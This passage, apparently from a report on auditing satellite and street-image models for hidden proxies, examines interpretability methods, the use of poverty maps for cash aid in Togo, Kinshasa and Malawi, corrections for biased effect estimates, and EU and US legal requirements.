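All of these features are easy to understand, but they can still be proxies. A manhole indicates a place with drains, which is usually a town, but it has no effect on a woman's weight. Lee and colleagues also interpret these features as signs of services and development, so the BMI model probably detects development more than anything specific to nutrition. The US car census had the same problem, since its 88 measures described only cars but predicted income, race and burglary.

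The number of photographs may also be a proxy. The researchers included it as an input so that clusters with many photographs would not seem to have more of everything. But volunteers probably take more photographs in towns and along main roads, so this input could directly indicate how urban a cluster is.

Shuffling can also hide a proxy. If street lights and traffic lights carry the same information, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so accuracy barely falls and both look unimportant. An auditor should therefore shuffle related features together.

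Named inputs still have a practical advantage because an auditor can change one by an exact amount and leave the others alone. For example, the auditor can raise the street-light count from 10 to 50 and measure how much the estimate changes.

### Comparing learned features with known quantities

The features of a convolutional network have no names, so researchers compare them with quantities measured separately. Levy, Lebeaux and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Images and Deep Learning to Identify Associations Between County-Level Mortality*, did this for death rates in 430 US counties. They collected 196 satellite images per county from the areas around four schools and trained a network to predict the county's death rate. The labels came from death certificates, so they avoid the circularity of the CDC's estimates for tracts.

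In 86 counties kept out of training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with actual death rates. A linear regression on demographic data alone reached 0.95, and a network that combined images with demographics reached 0.83. Extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.83 reflects how the researchers built the combined network. The study provides no evidence that images add to demographics, though the drop does not prove that they add nothing.

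Levy and colleagues then sorted the images into ten clusters with similar internal features and looked up the counties they came from. The clusters differed in education, income, region, race and age. The cluster with the highest death rate, 11 per 1,000 people, consisted mostly of images from Southeastern counties with below-average income and education. The audit found likely proxies that a health department would have missed if it had seen only the correlation of 0.72.

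The clusters do not prove that the network used any of these characteristics. A network that detected only real hazards would also group high-mortality counties together, and those counties would still tend to have fewer graduates. Levy and colleagues acknowledge this for college attendance and say they cannot separate features that only reflect demographics from those directly associated with mortality. A better test would compare images from counties with equal death rates but different levels of education.

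A rough calculation shows how much demographics could explain. If the image estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the demographic estimates, and no other connection with mortality, their correlation with actual death rates would be

0.76 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72

which is the published result. The researchers found strong associations between the image estimates and many of the demographic variables, so this explanation is plausible.

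Age is especially suspect because the study used crude death rates, which are not adjusted for it. In the demographic regression, a five-year increase in average age was associated with 214 more deaths per 100,000 people, against an overall rate of 790. A network that recognised retirement areas would predict high mortality there even if nothing in the neighbourhood were harmful.

The researchers also used SHAP to draw heat maps. Sidewalks, driveways, curved roads and baseball fields, which suggest prosperous suburbs, were associated with lower mortality, while the shadows of buildings and trees were associated with higher mortality. Shadows could indicate tall buildings, but their length also depends on the time of day and the season, so the network may have picked up on when the satellite passed.

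### Incomes and land use in five French cities

Heat maps are easier to summarise when researchers overlay them on a land-use map. Levy Abitbol and Karsai (2020), in *Socioeconomic correlations of urban patterns inferred from aerial images*, trained separate networks for Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Lille. Each network placed squares 200 metres wide into five income groups, with correlations between predicted and actual groups of 0.65 to 0.71. For every type of land use, the researchers then calculated

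activation ratio = share of the heat map's total / share of the picture's area

If housing covers 40% of a picture and has 60% of the activation, its ratio of activation to area is 1.5. Ratios calculated across thousands of pictures are much better evidence than a few selected heat maps.

Housing had a ratio above 1 in every city, for both rich and poor predictions. Roads generally had a ratio above 1 for poor predictions. Levy Abitbol and Karsai conclude that the networks relied mostly on residential areas and largely disregarded the surroundings, although these are informative. For example, low- and medium-density housing was more likely to be poor when it was near a railway or fast road.

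If that is right, it is fairly reassuring for an income model, because houses are more closely connected to their residents' incomes than a nearby motorway is. But the study used Guided Grad-CAM, the method whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Its maps tend to follow edges. Roofs, parked cars and garden walls have many edges, while fields and water have few, so housing might score above 1 whatever the network had learned. Repeating the calculation with an untrained network would test this inference from the two studies.

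Levy Abitbol and Karsai advise caution for other reasons, including the unknown effect of the choice of network.

### Pasting trees and roads into satellite images

Sorek-Hamer and colleagues took satellite images of greenery, roads, industry and housing, pasted patches of greenery, road or housing over part of each one, and compared their pollution network's PM2.5 estimates before and after. The estimates changed as they expected, for example falling when greenery was added. They conclude that the network learned relationships between urban features and pollution that agree with the physics.

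Unlike a correlation, this test shows that the output responds to the image. It is less clear which part of the change matters, because a patch of trees pasted over a road also removes the road. The researchers could have pasted a neutral surface over the same area to separate the two effects.

The test also checked whether the network had recovered the inputs of the land-use regressions behind its labels. A network can recover those inputs well and still misestimate pollution. This one lowered its estimate in response to greenery, as expected, which is probably why it underestimated pollution over Central Park. An audit that checks only whether a response seems sensible would not flag this behaviour.

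### Concepts inside a network

Income and race are not objects that anyone can paste into an image, but researchers can look for them in a network's internal features. A probe, such as a new final layer trained to predict income, finds a direction in the features along which income rises. Let v be that direction, with a length of 1, f an image's features measured from their average, and w the weights that the final layer gives them. Removing income means subtracting the part of f that lies along v, which lowers the estimate by

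(v · f) × (v · w)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. v · f is the image's position along the income direction, which a probe measures, and v · w is how strongly the estimate responds to that direction. If v · f is 3 and v · w is 0.4, removing income lowers the estimate by 1.2. If v · w is zero, an auditor can still read income from the features, but removing it doesn't change the estimate.

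A concept test measures the second factor. In the best-known method, TCAV, an auditor collects example images of a concept, such as vegetation, and trains a classifier to separate their features from those of other images. The classifier gives the direction v. The auditor then calculates how the output changes with a small step in that direction. For earlier layers, the gradient replaces w.

In *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) applied TCAV to models that estimate household income in Paris and a liveability score in 13 Dutch cities from aerial images. They tested seven concepts, including water, vegetation and three densities of housing. In Paris, vegetation was associated with higher incomes, while medium-density housing and paved surfaces were associated with low to middle incomes. Moving an image's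 features towards vegetation raised the income estimate most in rich areas.

Before these tests, the researchers had trained the network to give similar features to places with similar incomes. This raised R² for income from 0.55 to 0.65 and arranged the features roughly along a line from poor to rich. They argue that this training makes the concepts easier to interpret, but it could also make the tests less informative, because on such a line almost any concept must point towards either the rich or the poor end. A positive result for vegetation may then show little more than that green areas of Paris tend to be rich.

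The example images can also combine several concepts. The vegetation examples were at least 90% vegetation, so they contained hardly any buildings or roads, and the direction learned from them partly represents low density. Obadic and colleagues also warn that geographical concepts change with image resolution, definition and culture. A "wealth" concept would be even harder to define, because the examples would need to show rich areas that were not also greener, newer or less dense than other areas.

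Removing a concept from a network also cannot establish whether the network uses that concept. Suppose a pollution network uses only traffic, and traffic is heavier in poor districts. A probe for income will partly pick up traffic, so removing the income direction will change the pollution estimates even though the network never used income. A change therefore shows only that the network uses something correlated with income. If the estimates do not change, the network may still use income, because the information may also be present in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

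In later work on a vision-language model, the two kinds of evidence diverged sharply. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose internal values are public. A probe perfectly distinguished prompts describing an expected relationship between neighbourhood form and pedestrian activity from prompts describing the reverse. But when the researchers shifted the model's features along the probe's direction while it generated tables of neighbourhood data, the statistic they were tracking stayed the same in all six tables. In separate short-answer tests, similar edits changed the scores of the possible answers, but not the final answer about pedestrian activity.

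Those tests used text. For street images, the researchers replaced the model's internal features for an edited picture with its features for an unedited control. This weakened the edit's effect on the model's ratings more than a random change of the same size did, which is good evidence that the ratings depended on those features. In a smaller version of the model, the replacement weakened the effect no more than the random change did.

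### Finding concepts without naming them first

Probes and concept tests find only what an auditor thinks to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts chosen in advance. It converts a model's features into a new set in which only a few are active for any one place, in the hope that each corresponds to a single recognisable thing.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that convert map coordinates into general-purpose features. Some of the new features were active for one kind of landscape in one region, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin. Another was active for both farmland and deserts around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Those places share a region but not an appearance, so a place-identity proxy inside a model could look like this. Such a feature is unsurprising in models that receive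 coordinates, but it would be a warning sign in an image model. The method also exposed visual artefacts in satellite images of Greenland.

General-purpose satellite features already contain information about neighbourhoods. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) found that, in six US metropolitan areas, they were most informative about outcomes closely tied to the built environment. Betti and colleagues caution that a poverty estimate based on such features may rely on infrastructure instead of more meaningful signs of poverty.

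However, features that match few concepts are not necessarily easier to interpret. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with a control that had to build its output from random directions. For one widely used set of satellite features, a typical original feature matched 12 of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, while 88% of the trained autoencoder's features matched at most one. But most of the autoencoder's features matched none, and the control's features were similarly selective. The trained autoencoder reconstructed the original data better than the control. Benson and colleagues tried two applications, including detecting places unlike the training data, and judged neither reliable enough for practical use.

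### Editing a street photograph

Editing the image requires no access to a model's internal values. In *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, Tang and Law (2026) tested edits to 50 street photographs from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. A vision-language model proposed five small changes to each photograph, and an image editor made them. GPT-5.4 then checked whether each edit showed the same place, affected only the intended part and looked realistic. Of the 250 proposed edits, 177 passed. Of the 73 that failed, 45 had no visible change in the intended part, and 25 had changes elsewhere.

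The researchers used a model trained on *Place Pulse* comparisons to score the edited photographs from 0 to 10, where higher means safer.

| Edit | Valid edits | Average change in safety score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting a crosswalk | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repairing a façade | 4 | +0.52 | 0.11 to 0.95 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
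| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |

The average score fell after pruning, even though pruning opens up views along a street and should make it feel safer. The interval includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of a drop. Tang and Law suggest that the model may have learned that more green means safer. The result for crosswalks is clearer but odd, since the score concerns safety from crime. Fresh paint may be a sign of a well-funded district, or raters may have been thinking about traffic.

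Responses also varied by city, from an average of +0.74 in Santiago to −0.14 in Abuja. A city should therefore run such a test on its own streets.

Some of these changes could come from the editing software. Such software can slightly alter the colour and texture of a whole picture, and the checking model had instructions to accept minor changes like these. Ramos and colleagues found that networks' features can contain traces of image processing, so a safety model might respond to them. Tang and Law compared each edited picture with the original photograph, which does not rule this out.

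In their streetscape experiment, Zhang and colleagues controlled for unintended changes by the image editor. They passed each of 12 generated scenes through the same editor with an instruction to make no intentional visible change, then compared the themed edits with that version. Edits with a nature theme raised GPT-4o's ratings of how safe, beautiful, lively and wealthy the street looked. Greenery therefore seems to be a cue for both safety and wealth in this model.

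### Why one edit can change several cues

Even with that control, an edit may change more than its description suggests. One reason is that the parts of a picture add up to 100%, so adding trees means less of something else. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models*, generated street scenes of Chicago and Orlando with requested shares of trees, sky, buildings and road. In one series, the requested share of trees rose from 9% to 23% while that of sky fell from 15% to 1%. In the resulting pictures, trees rose from 5% to 15% and sky fell from 22% to 7%. If a model's poverty estimate changed across this series, the cause could be the trees, the sky or both.

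Another reason is that editing software learns from real photographs, in which cues occur together. Scenes generated for Chicago had denser buildings and narrower streets, while those for Orlando had wider roads and more vegetation. Green streets also tend to be well kept, so an editor asked for trees may repair the pavement too. Suppose an estimate responds to greenery with strength β_G and to upkeep with strength β_U, and each unit of added greenery brings b units of better upkeep. The measured effect of greenery is then

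β_G + b × β_U

If β_G is 0, β_U is 2 and b is 0.5, the effect is 1. The auditor would conclude that the model relies on trees, although it does not use them.

Edited images also do not reliably follow the written instruction. When Chen, Liang and colleagues fixed the road layout and varied the requested share of road from 6% to 36%, the road in the pictures hardly changed. An auditor should therefore segment each picture before and after editing and measure every cue that might matter. Making four versions of each street, one for each combination of with or without extra greenery and with or without repairs, would help separate the effects of greenery and repairs.

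Edited images can also test the human ratings used to train a safety model. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) removed pedestrians and vehicles from street images and asked people to rate both versions. Ratings of vibrancy changed significantly for 65% of participants, and ratings on other dimensions for 35% to 50%. The ratings, and any model trained on them, therefore depend partly on which people and vehicles were in the street when the image was taken.

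### What each method would detect

None of these studies compared all the methods on one model. The table is therefore an inference from their designs.

| Method | Wealth | Race | Roads and density | Identity of the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts | Names the signs, such as cars, but not what they stand for | Only through objects associated with race, such as car makes | Good, if the list includes roads, lights and buildings | Poor |
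| Comparison with known quantities | Finds an association | Finds an association | Finds an association | Finds regional groups |
| Concept tests and removal | Possible, but hard to separate from greenery or density | Possible with census data | Good for visible land cover | Possible with location labels |
| Edited images | Good for single signs, such as upkeep | Possible for cues such as shop signs | Good for small features, poor for street layout | Poor |

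Race is the least tested of the four. The mortality study found an association between its image clusters and race, but none of the edits or concept tests here examined race. An auditor could change the language of shop signs without changing the street's upkeep, and see whether the street's safety score falls. That would test one cue associated with residents' ethnicity, but a model could still use others, such as the type of housing.

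An edited-image audit can miss a model's use of wealth as a proxy if the model recognises the district and returns a typical value for it. Editing the image to repair one façade will then not change the estimate. An auditor might conclude that the model doesn't use signs of wealth, even though it has learned which districts are rich. Replacing the whole image with one from another district would expose this, so an auditor should do that before relying on an edit that had no effect.

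## What is checked between an estimate and a public decision

Researchers ran the audits described so far on research models. The best evidence of what governments check before they act comes from three cash programmes that African countries started during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their study of ten countries, Aiken and colleagues say that satellite-based poverty maps already guide social assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. The programmes' own records show that Togo was the only one of the three where a model's prediction of wealth decided which places received money.

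### Togo: a map chose the cantons

Togo launched its emergency programme, Novissi, in April 2020. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. When the government extended Novissi to rural areas later that year with the charity GiveDirectly, it decided to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units.

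Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped choose the 100 cantons in Togo where people could receive aid. They averaged predicted wealth over each canton from a public map of squares 2.4 kilometres wide, giving more weight to populated squares. The map's training labels came from household surveys in neighbouring countries, not from Togo. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* lists roofing materials, roads and terrain among the visible features that separated richer cantons from poorer ones. People registered to vote outside the 100 cantons were ineligible, however poor they were.

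Within the cantons, a second model estimated each phone subscriber's poverty from call records. The programme had enough money for 29% of those who registered.

The researchers checked the map against a national survey from 2018 and 2019. Across cantons, predicted wealth had a correlation of 0.57 with surveyed consumption and a rank correlation of 0.52. The true agreement may be better, because the survey did not sample enough households to represent each canton. Canton averages from the phone model had a correlation of 0.84 with the satellite map, but they matched the survey no better than the map did. Two models that both detect how urban a canton is would also agree closely, so the 0.84 is weak evidence that either model is accurate.

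The study also simulated several ways of choosing recipients. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% of people each one would have reached.

| Way of choosing recipients | Within the 100 cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 29% |
| Satellite map of cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Survey-based map of prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
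| Phone data | 47% | 50% |

Nationally, the satellite map did far better than chance. Among the 100 cantons, it was barely better than random selection, and a coarser map made from a survey did better. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the satellite map had already been used to select these cantons, so their predicted wealth was similar. The drop is still consistent with results from other countries, where satellite maps are better at separating rural places from towns than at ranking rural places against each other. Paying farm workers first, which requires neither images nor phone records, reached more of the poor than the satellite map in both tests.

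The measure of "true" poverty within the cantons was also an estimate. The researchers could not ask about consumption in the phone survey, so they calculated it from 12 household characteristics. That formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, but a version fitted only to rural households explained 17%.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues audited each targeting method for fairness. They compared the share of each group that would receive aid with the share that was poor, by sex, ethnicity, religion, age and type of household. No method achieved parity for every group, and targeting by location produced the largest gaps. The researchers present the audit as part of their evaluation of the programme, not as a condition for starting payments.

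The paper also ranks the phone model's features, and where a person made calls was among the most important. A model using only call locations had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption nationally, compared with 0.46 for the full model. Much of the phone score's accuracy therefore came from which part of the country a subscriber lived in, a clear example of a place proxy. The paper describes no comparable examination of the satellite map, which could exclude whole cantons. GiveDirectly has since said that this kind of targeting works best as a supplement to conventional methods, especially in a crisis.

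### Kinshasa and Malawi: proxies in plain view

The Congolese programme, STEP-KIN, covered Kinshasa, where there had been no census since 1984. Mukherjee, Bermeo and colleagues (2023), in *Digital-First Approach to Emergency Cash Transfers*, explain that planners first used satellite data to find places too crowded for people to stay two metres apart. They then scored those places with a simple sum:

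score = precarious construction + building density + flood risk + lack of access to jobs

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the programme kept the highest-scoring fifth of areas, which led to a list of 71 neighbourhoods. No model predicted anyone's wealth, and the proxies are all listed, so an official can dispute them without a heat map.

Construction and flood risk can only be 0 or 1, so they carry the most weight in the total. A shanty town with scattered houses might score 1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.7, while a dense, solidly built district on a flood plain might score 0 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.2 and rank above it. The right order depends on whether the aim is to relieve poverty or reduce exposure to disaster.

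Phone records then narrowed eligibility to subscribers who had no smartphone, used a prepaid plan, spent less than $5 a month and made no international calls. The average subscriber in the country spends about $3, so the spending limit probably excluded few people. Far more were excluded, regardless of need, because only one of four phone companies took part in the first phases, and its customers held 16% of the eligible numbers. About 300,000 people enrolled, on a first-come, first-served basis. Mukherjee and colleagues report a survey of recipients after payment, but write that the accuracy of the targeting is "still unknown" and that the validity of the score needs further study.

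In Malawi, images played an even smaller part. The government wanted to reach 35% of the people in four cities. According to *Malawi COVID-19 Urban Cash Intervention Process Evaluation Report* (Paul, Msowoya and colleagues, 2021), the government chose poor "hotspots" using city councils' profiles and earlier reports on housing and incomes. The World Food Programme and the International Labour Organization then checked the choice in Blantyre and Lilongwe against household survey data and very detailed satellite images.

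The analysts found no wrongly included areas among the government's hotspots, which covered 96 square kilometres in Blantyre and 163 in Lilongwe. They found only 3.5 square kilometres of poor settlement that the government had missed in Blantyre, and 12 in Lilongwe. However, they searched the images for dense areas with poor-quality houses, which were also among the government's criteria. The agreement therefore shows that officials applied those criteria consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the residents were poor. The survey data gave some independent evidence of poverty. When evaluators later asked households about the selection of hotspots, satisfaction was lowest in Blantyre, at 68%, compared with 80% to 83% in the other three cities.

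The people who registered households also relied on appearances. They had two days in each hotspot and a target of 30 registrations a day, so they judged quickly which households looked poor enough to register. Nobody cross-checked those judgements. Privacy International's *COVID-19 Urban Cash Intervention* criticises the programme's lack of transparency about how it selected neighbourhoods and warns that people missing from the data could lose out.

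None of the three accounts describes an interpretability audit of an image model before payments began. There is also no documented case anywhere of such an audit stopping or changing a deployment.

Government use of street-image models is even less documented. In the clearest municipal examples, the models detect things that are directly visible. San José, California, for instance, has tested cameras on a city vehicle to train software that detects potholes and vehicles in which people appear to live. There is no well-documented case of a city using street-image estimates of poverty, illness or perceived safety to distribute money or inspections. The Phoenix study of redlining recommends its estimates for policy, and the New York sidewalk study compares simulated policies, but neither describes a decision that a city made.

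### Judging a programme by predicted wealth

Governments and donors also want to know whether a programme worked. They may be tempted to compare predicted wealth in places with and without the programme if nobody surveyed the villages afterwards. Aiken and colleagues cite two studies that used satellite estimates to evaluate programmes, one of them on access to electricity.

But a programme can change the proxy itself, as handing out metal roofs would. Let τ be the true effect of a programme on wealth. Suppose the model passes on a fraction k of real differences in wealth, and that the programme's visible works add d points to the estimate whatever happens to anyone's income. The comparison will then give

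estimated effect = k × τ + d

If a road raises village wealth by 2 points on an index from 0 to 100, k is 0.79, and the model adds 4 points for the road itself, the estimated gain is 0.79 × 2 + 4 ≈ 5.6 points, almost three times the true effect. For a cash grant with the same true effect but no visible change from above, the estimate would be 1.6 points. A ministry comparing the two estimates would conclude that roads reduce poverty three and a half times as much as cash, although in this example they have the same effect.

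Two studies from 2025 offer corrections, one for each part of that formula.

### Undoing the shrinkage

The idea in *One Map, Many Trials*, by Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, is that one team should be able to publish a wealth map that many others can use to evaluate programmes without running new surveys. Their simpler method, linear calibration, sets aside some surveyed places that the model has not seen and fits a line through its predictions there:

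prediction = k × true wealth + m + random error

Anyone using the map then reverses the line:

corrected prediction = (prediction − m) / k

In the cash example, this turns 1.6 points back into 2. The random error must be unrelated to the programme, and k must be the same in the places studied as in those used for calibration.

Dividing by k to correct the map enlarges the random error along with the real differences. If k and R² are both 0.75, the average squared error for a single village rises from 25% to 33% of the variation in wealth. The corrected map is therefore better for comparing the averages of large groups but worse for estimating the wealth of a single village. The correction also increases a programme's estimated effect and its statistical uncertainty by the same factor, so it does not make an unclear result any clearer.

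The second method uses Tweedie's formula, a result from the 1950s about recovering a quantity from a noisy measurement of it:

corrected prediction = (prediction + σ² × slope of log p) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the random error and p is the density of the predictions, or how common each predicted value is. The extra term lets the correction vary along the wealth scale. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve.

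The researchers tested both methods in simulations where they knew the true effects. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects change one-for-one with true ones.

| Method | Average error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.535 |
| Training that penalises errors at the extremes | 0.37 | 0.641 |
| New survey data for 10% of places | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Linear calibration | 0.05 | 1.008 |
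| Tweedie's formula | 0.04 | 0.995 |

In survey data from about 69,000 village and neighbourhood clusters in 30 African countries, Tweedie's formula raised the slope for district averages from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points.

There is a puzzle in these results. The study says that it set k to 1 in its tests of Tweedie's formula, to isolate the contribution of the extra term. But if p is the density of a group's own predictions, as in the published formula, the extra term averages out to zero across that group:

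∫ (p′ / p) × p = ∫ p′ = 0

When k is 1, the formula should leave the difference between two groups' averages unchanged. The reported improvement presumably comes from how the researchers estimated p or σ², which the formula does not show. Until that is clear, linear calibration is the safer choice for an evaluator because it did nearly as well in the simulations and is easy to follow.

A test on real aid projects also leaves open whether the corrected map can be used to measure what a project changed. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud took districts with Chinese or World Bank projects and compared villages there, three to eight years later, with villages elsewhere, once using surveyed wealth and once using predictions. On their measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the uncorrected predictions scored 0.958 and those corrected with Tweedie's formula scored 0.998. But districts that attract projects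 may have been richer or poorer to begin with, so the test shows only that the corrected map reproduces differences between places.

The calibration has the same limitation, because k comes from comparing places. Suppose predictions capture 79% of the differences between villages but only 20% of the change caused by a cash grant. A true gain of 2 points appears as 0.4, and dividing by 0.79 raises it only to 0.5. In the road example, the correction increases the error because it also divides the false 4 points by k, raising the estimate from 5.6 to 7.1. The researchers warn that their methods correct only shrinkage and that users should not treat the corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

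### Removing errors that follow the programme

Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, address the false 4 points. Let X record whether a place has the programme and let ν be the model's error there. Leaving aside ordinary confounding, a regression of predictions on X gives on average

estimated effect = true effect + Cov(ν, X) / Var(X)

When X is yes or no, the last term is the average error in places with the programme minus the average error in places without it. An evaluator can measure this difference by collecting true values in a sample of both kinds of place and regressing the errors on X, then correct the estimated effect by subtracting the result. This is about the most direct test for a harmful proxy an agency could run, and it requires no access to the model.

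In one simulation with a bias of 0.025, an 80% chance of detecting the bias required more than 2,500 labelled points. Finding no bias in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Their other method prevents the bias during training. A second model, the adversary, measures how much the first model's errors reveal about X. Training then minimises

prediction loss − α × adversary's loss

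so the first model scores well only if its predictions are accurate and its errors carry little information about the programme. The researcher chooses α. If it is too low, the bias remains. If it is too high, the predictions become useless, since a coin flip would also have errors unrelated to roads.

Sanford and colleagues tested this on forest cover in Africa, using satellite data and about 20,000 points that people had labelled from detailed images. In a simulation, they assigned forest cover at random, so roads had no true effect on it, but they made the satellite data look greener in places that were less likely to have a road. With an ordinary model, the estimates showed roads reducing forest. Both the subtraction and the adversary brought the average estimate to zero.

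With real roads and forest, the ordinary model exaggerated how much sparser forest is near a road. Both corrections recovered the hand-label figure, and the adversarial one did so more precisely. But results from single training runs were unstable, and sometimes an ordinary model or the hand labels alone did better.

Nobody has shown that this works for wealth, and it would be difficult to apply. A person can label forest from a sharper photograph, but labelling wealth requires interviews. These would have to take place after the programme, in villages with and without it, because older surveys can't be used to detect errors that the new road causes. The adversary also needs data on X, so each programme needs its own model, and one map can no longer be used for many evaluations.

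### Acting only where the map is clear enough

Other researchers, in recent work, accept the errors and limit what an agency does with an uncertain estimate. In the August 2026 poverty maps by Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, the typical 90% interval is wide enough to cover two-fifths of the neighbourhoods in the data when centred on the average. For decisions about a poverty line, they let the method return "below", "above" or "indeterminate".

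The model first produces a range for each neighbourhood. The researchers then take surveyed neighbourhoods that the model has not seen and separate the poor ones, which are truly below a set line, from those above it. Suppose the line is 20 points and the agency is willing to misclassify at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods as above it. The researchers look at the lower ends of the ranges for the surveyed poor neighbourhoods and find the value that only 5% of them exceed. If that value is 17, the agency classifies a new neighbourhood as above the line only when the lower end of its range is over 17. The researchers set the rule for "below" in the same way, using the surveyed neighbourhoods above the line.

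| Method, with a line at 20 points | Poor places wrongly cleared | Other places wrongly flagged | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each estimate at face value | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard calibrated intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate calibration for each side | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The agency therefore gets a usable answer for about seven places in ten and knows which ones it still needs to visit. It can also set the two error limits separately, for example if it considers leaving out a poor village worse than paying a richer one.

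The researchers' aid procedure uses this classification to survey only uncertain neighbourhoods. The agency sets the share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss, and the method calculates how many uncertain neighbourhoods to survey and how many to pay without a survey, so that each eligible neighbourhood receives as much as possible. In the simulations, the procedure outperformed both paying every neighbourhood and surveying every neighbourhood at every limit from 0% to 30%.

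The size of that advantage depends on the budget. The simulations set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood once, so an agency that surveyed everyone would have no money left for aid, and almost any method would do better. With ten times the budget, surveying everyone would take a tenth of the money, and even a method that identified every eligible neighbourhood perfectly without a survey would give each one only 11% more aid (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). That figure is calculated from the study's design, which suits small emergency budgets better than large permanent programmes.

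The procedure limits how often the map is wrong but does not show why it is wrong. The published maps tend to assign direct payments to poor rural areas, no aid to dense urban centres and surveyors to many smaller cities. The model had no labels showing which places were urban, but if it uses dense building as a sign of wealth, its mistakes will fall mostly on the urban poor. Suppose a tenth of poor neighbourhoods are urban, and the method wrongly classifies 40% of those as not poor but only 1% of the rural ones. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%, within the 5% limit. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues suggest, as future work, calibrating separately for groups that matter to policy, which requires enough surveyed neighbourhoods in each group.

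### Legal duties before use

Whether the law requires any of these checks depends on how a public body uses the estimate. Annex III of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services on behalf of a public authority. Togo's phone score would fit that description if an EU government used it.

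A map that selects districts is harder to classify because the text refers to the eligibility of natural persons. If people must live in a selected district to receive a payment, there is a good argument that the map helps to decide their eligibility, but the wording is not conclusive. The closest entries on policing concern the risk that a particular person will commit an offence or become a victim, so a map of predicted crime by street may fall outside them. The list does not include maps of pollution or average health that only inform planning. These interpretations are based on the Act's text, not on a court ruling.

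For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to use data suited to the place where the system will operate. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The Act does not specifically require a test for proxies. Under a narrow reading, a developer could comply by comparing error rates between ethnic groups, without checking whether a health model simply estimates income.

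The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, so a public body should check the current text for the date that applies to it.

The United States has no equivalent general law. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. A map that officials treat as one input among several may not count as a principal basis. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, which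 would run most programmes based on street images.

The March 2024 memorandum that it replaced instructed agencies to assess whether a model could use other attributes as proxies for a protected characteristic such as race, and whether this would significantly affect the model's performance. The 2025 version calls for agencies to consider effects on civil rights but does not repeat that instruction.
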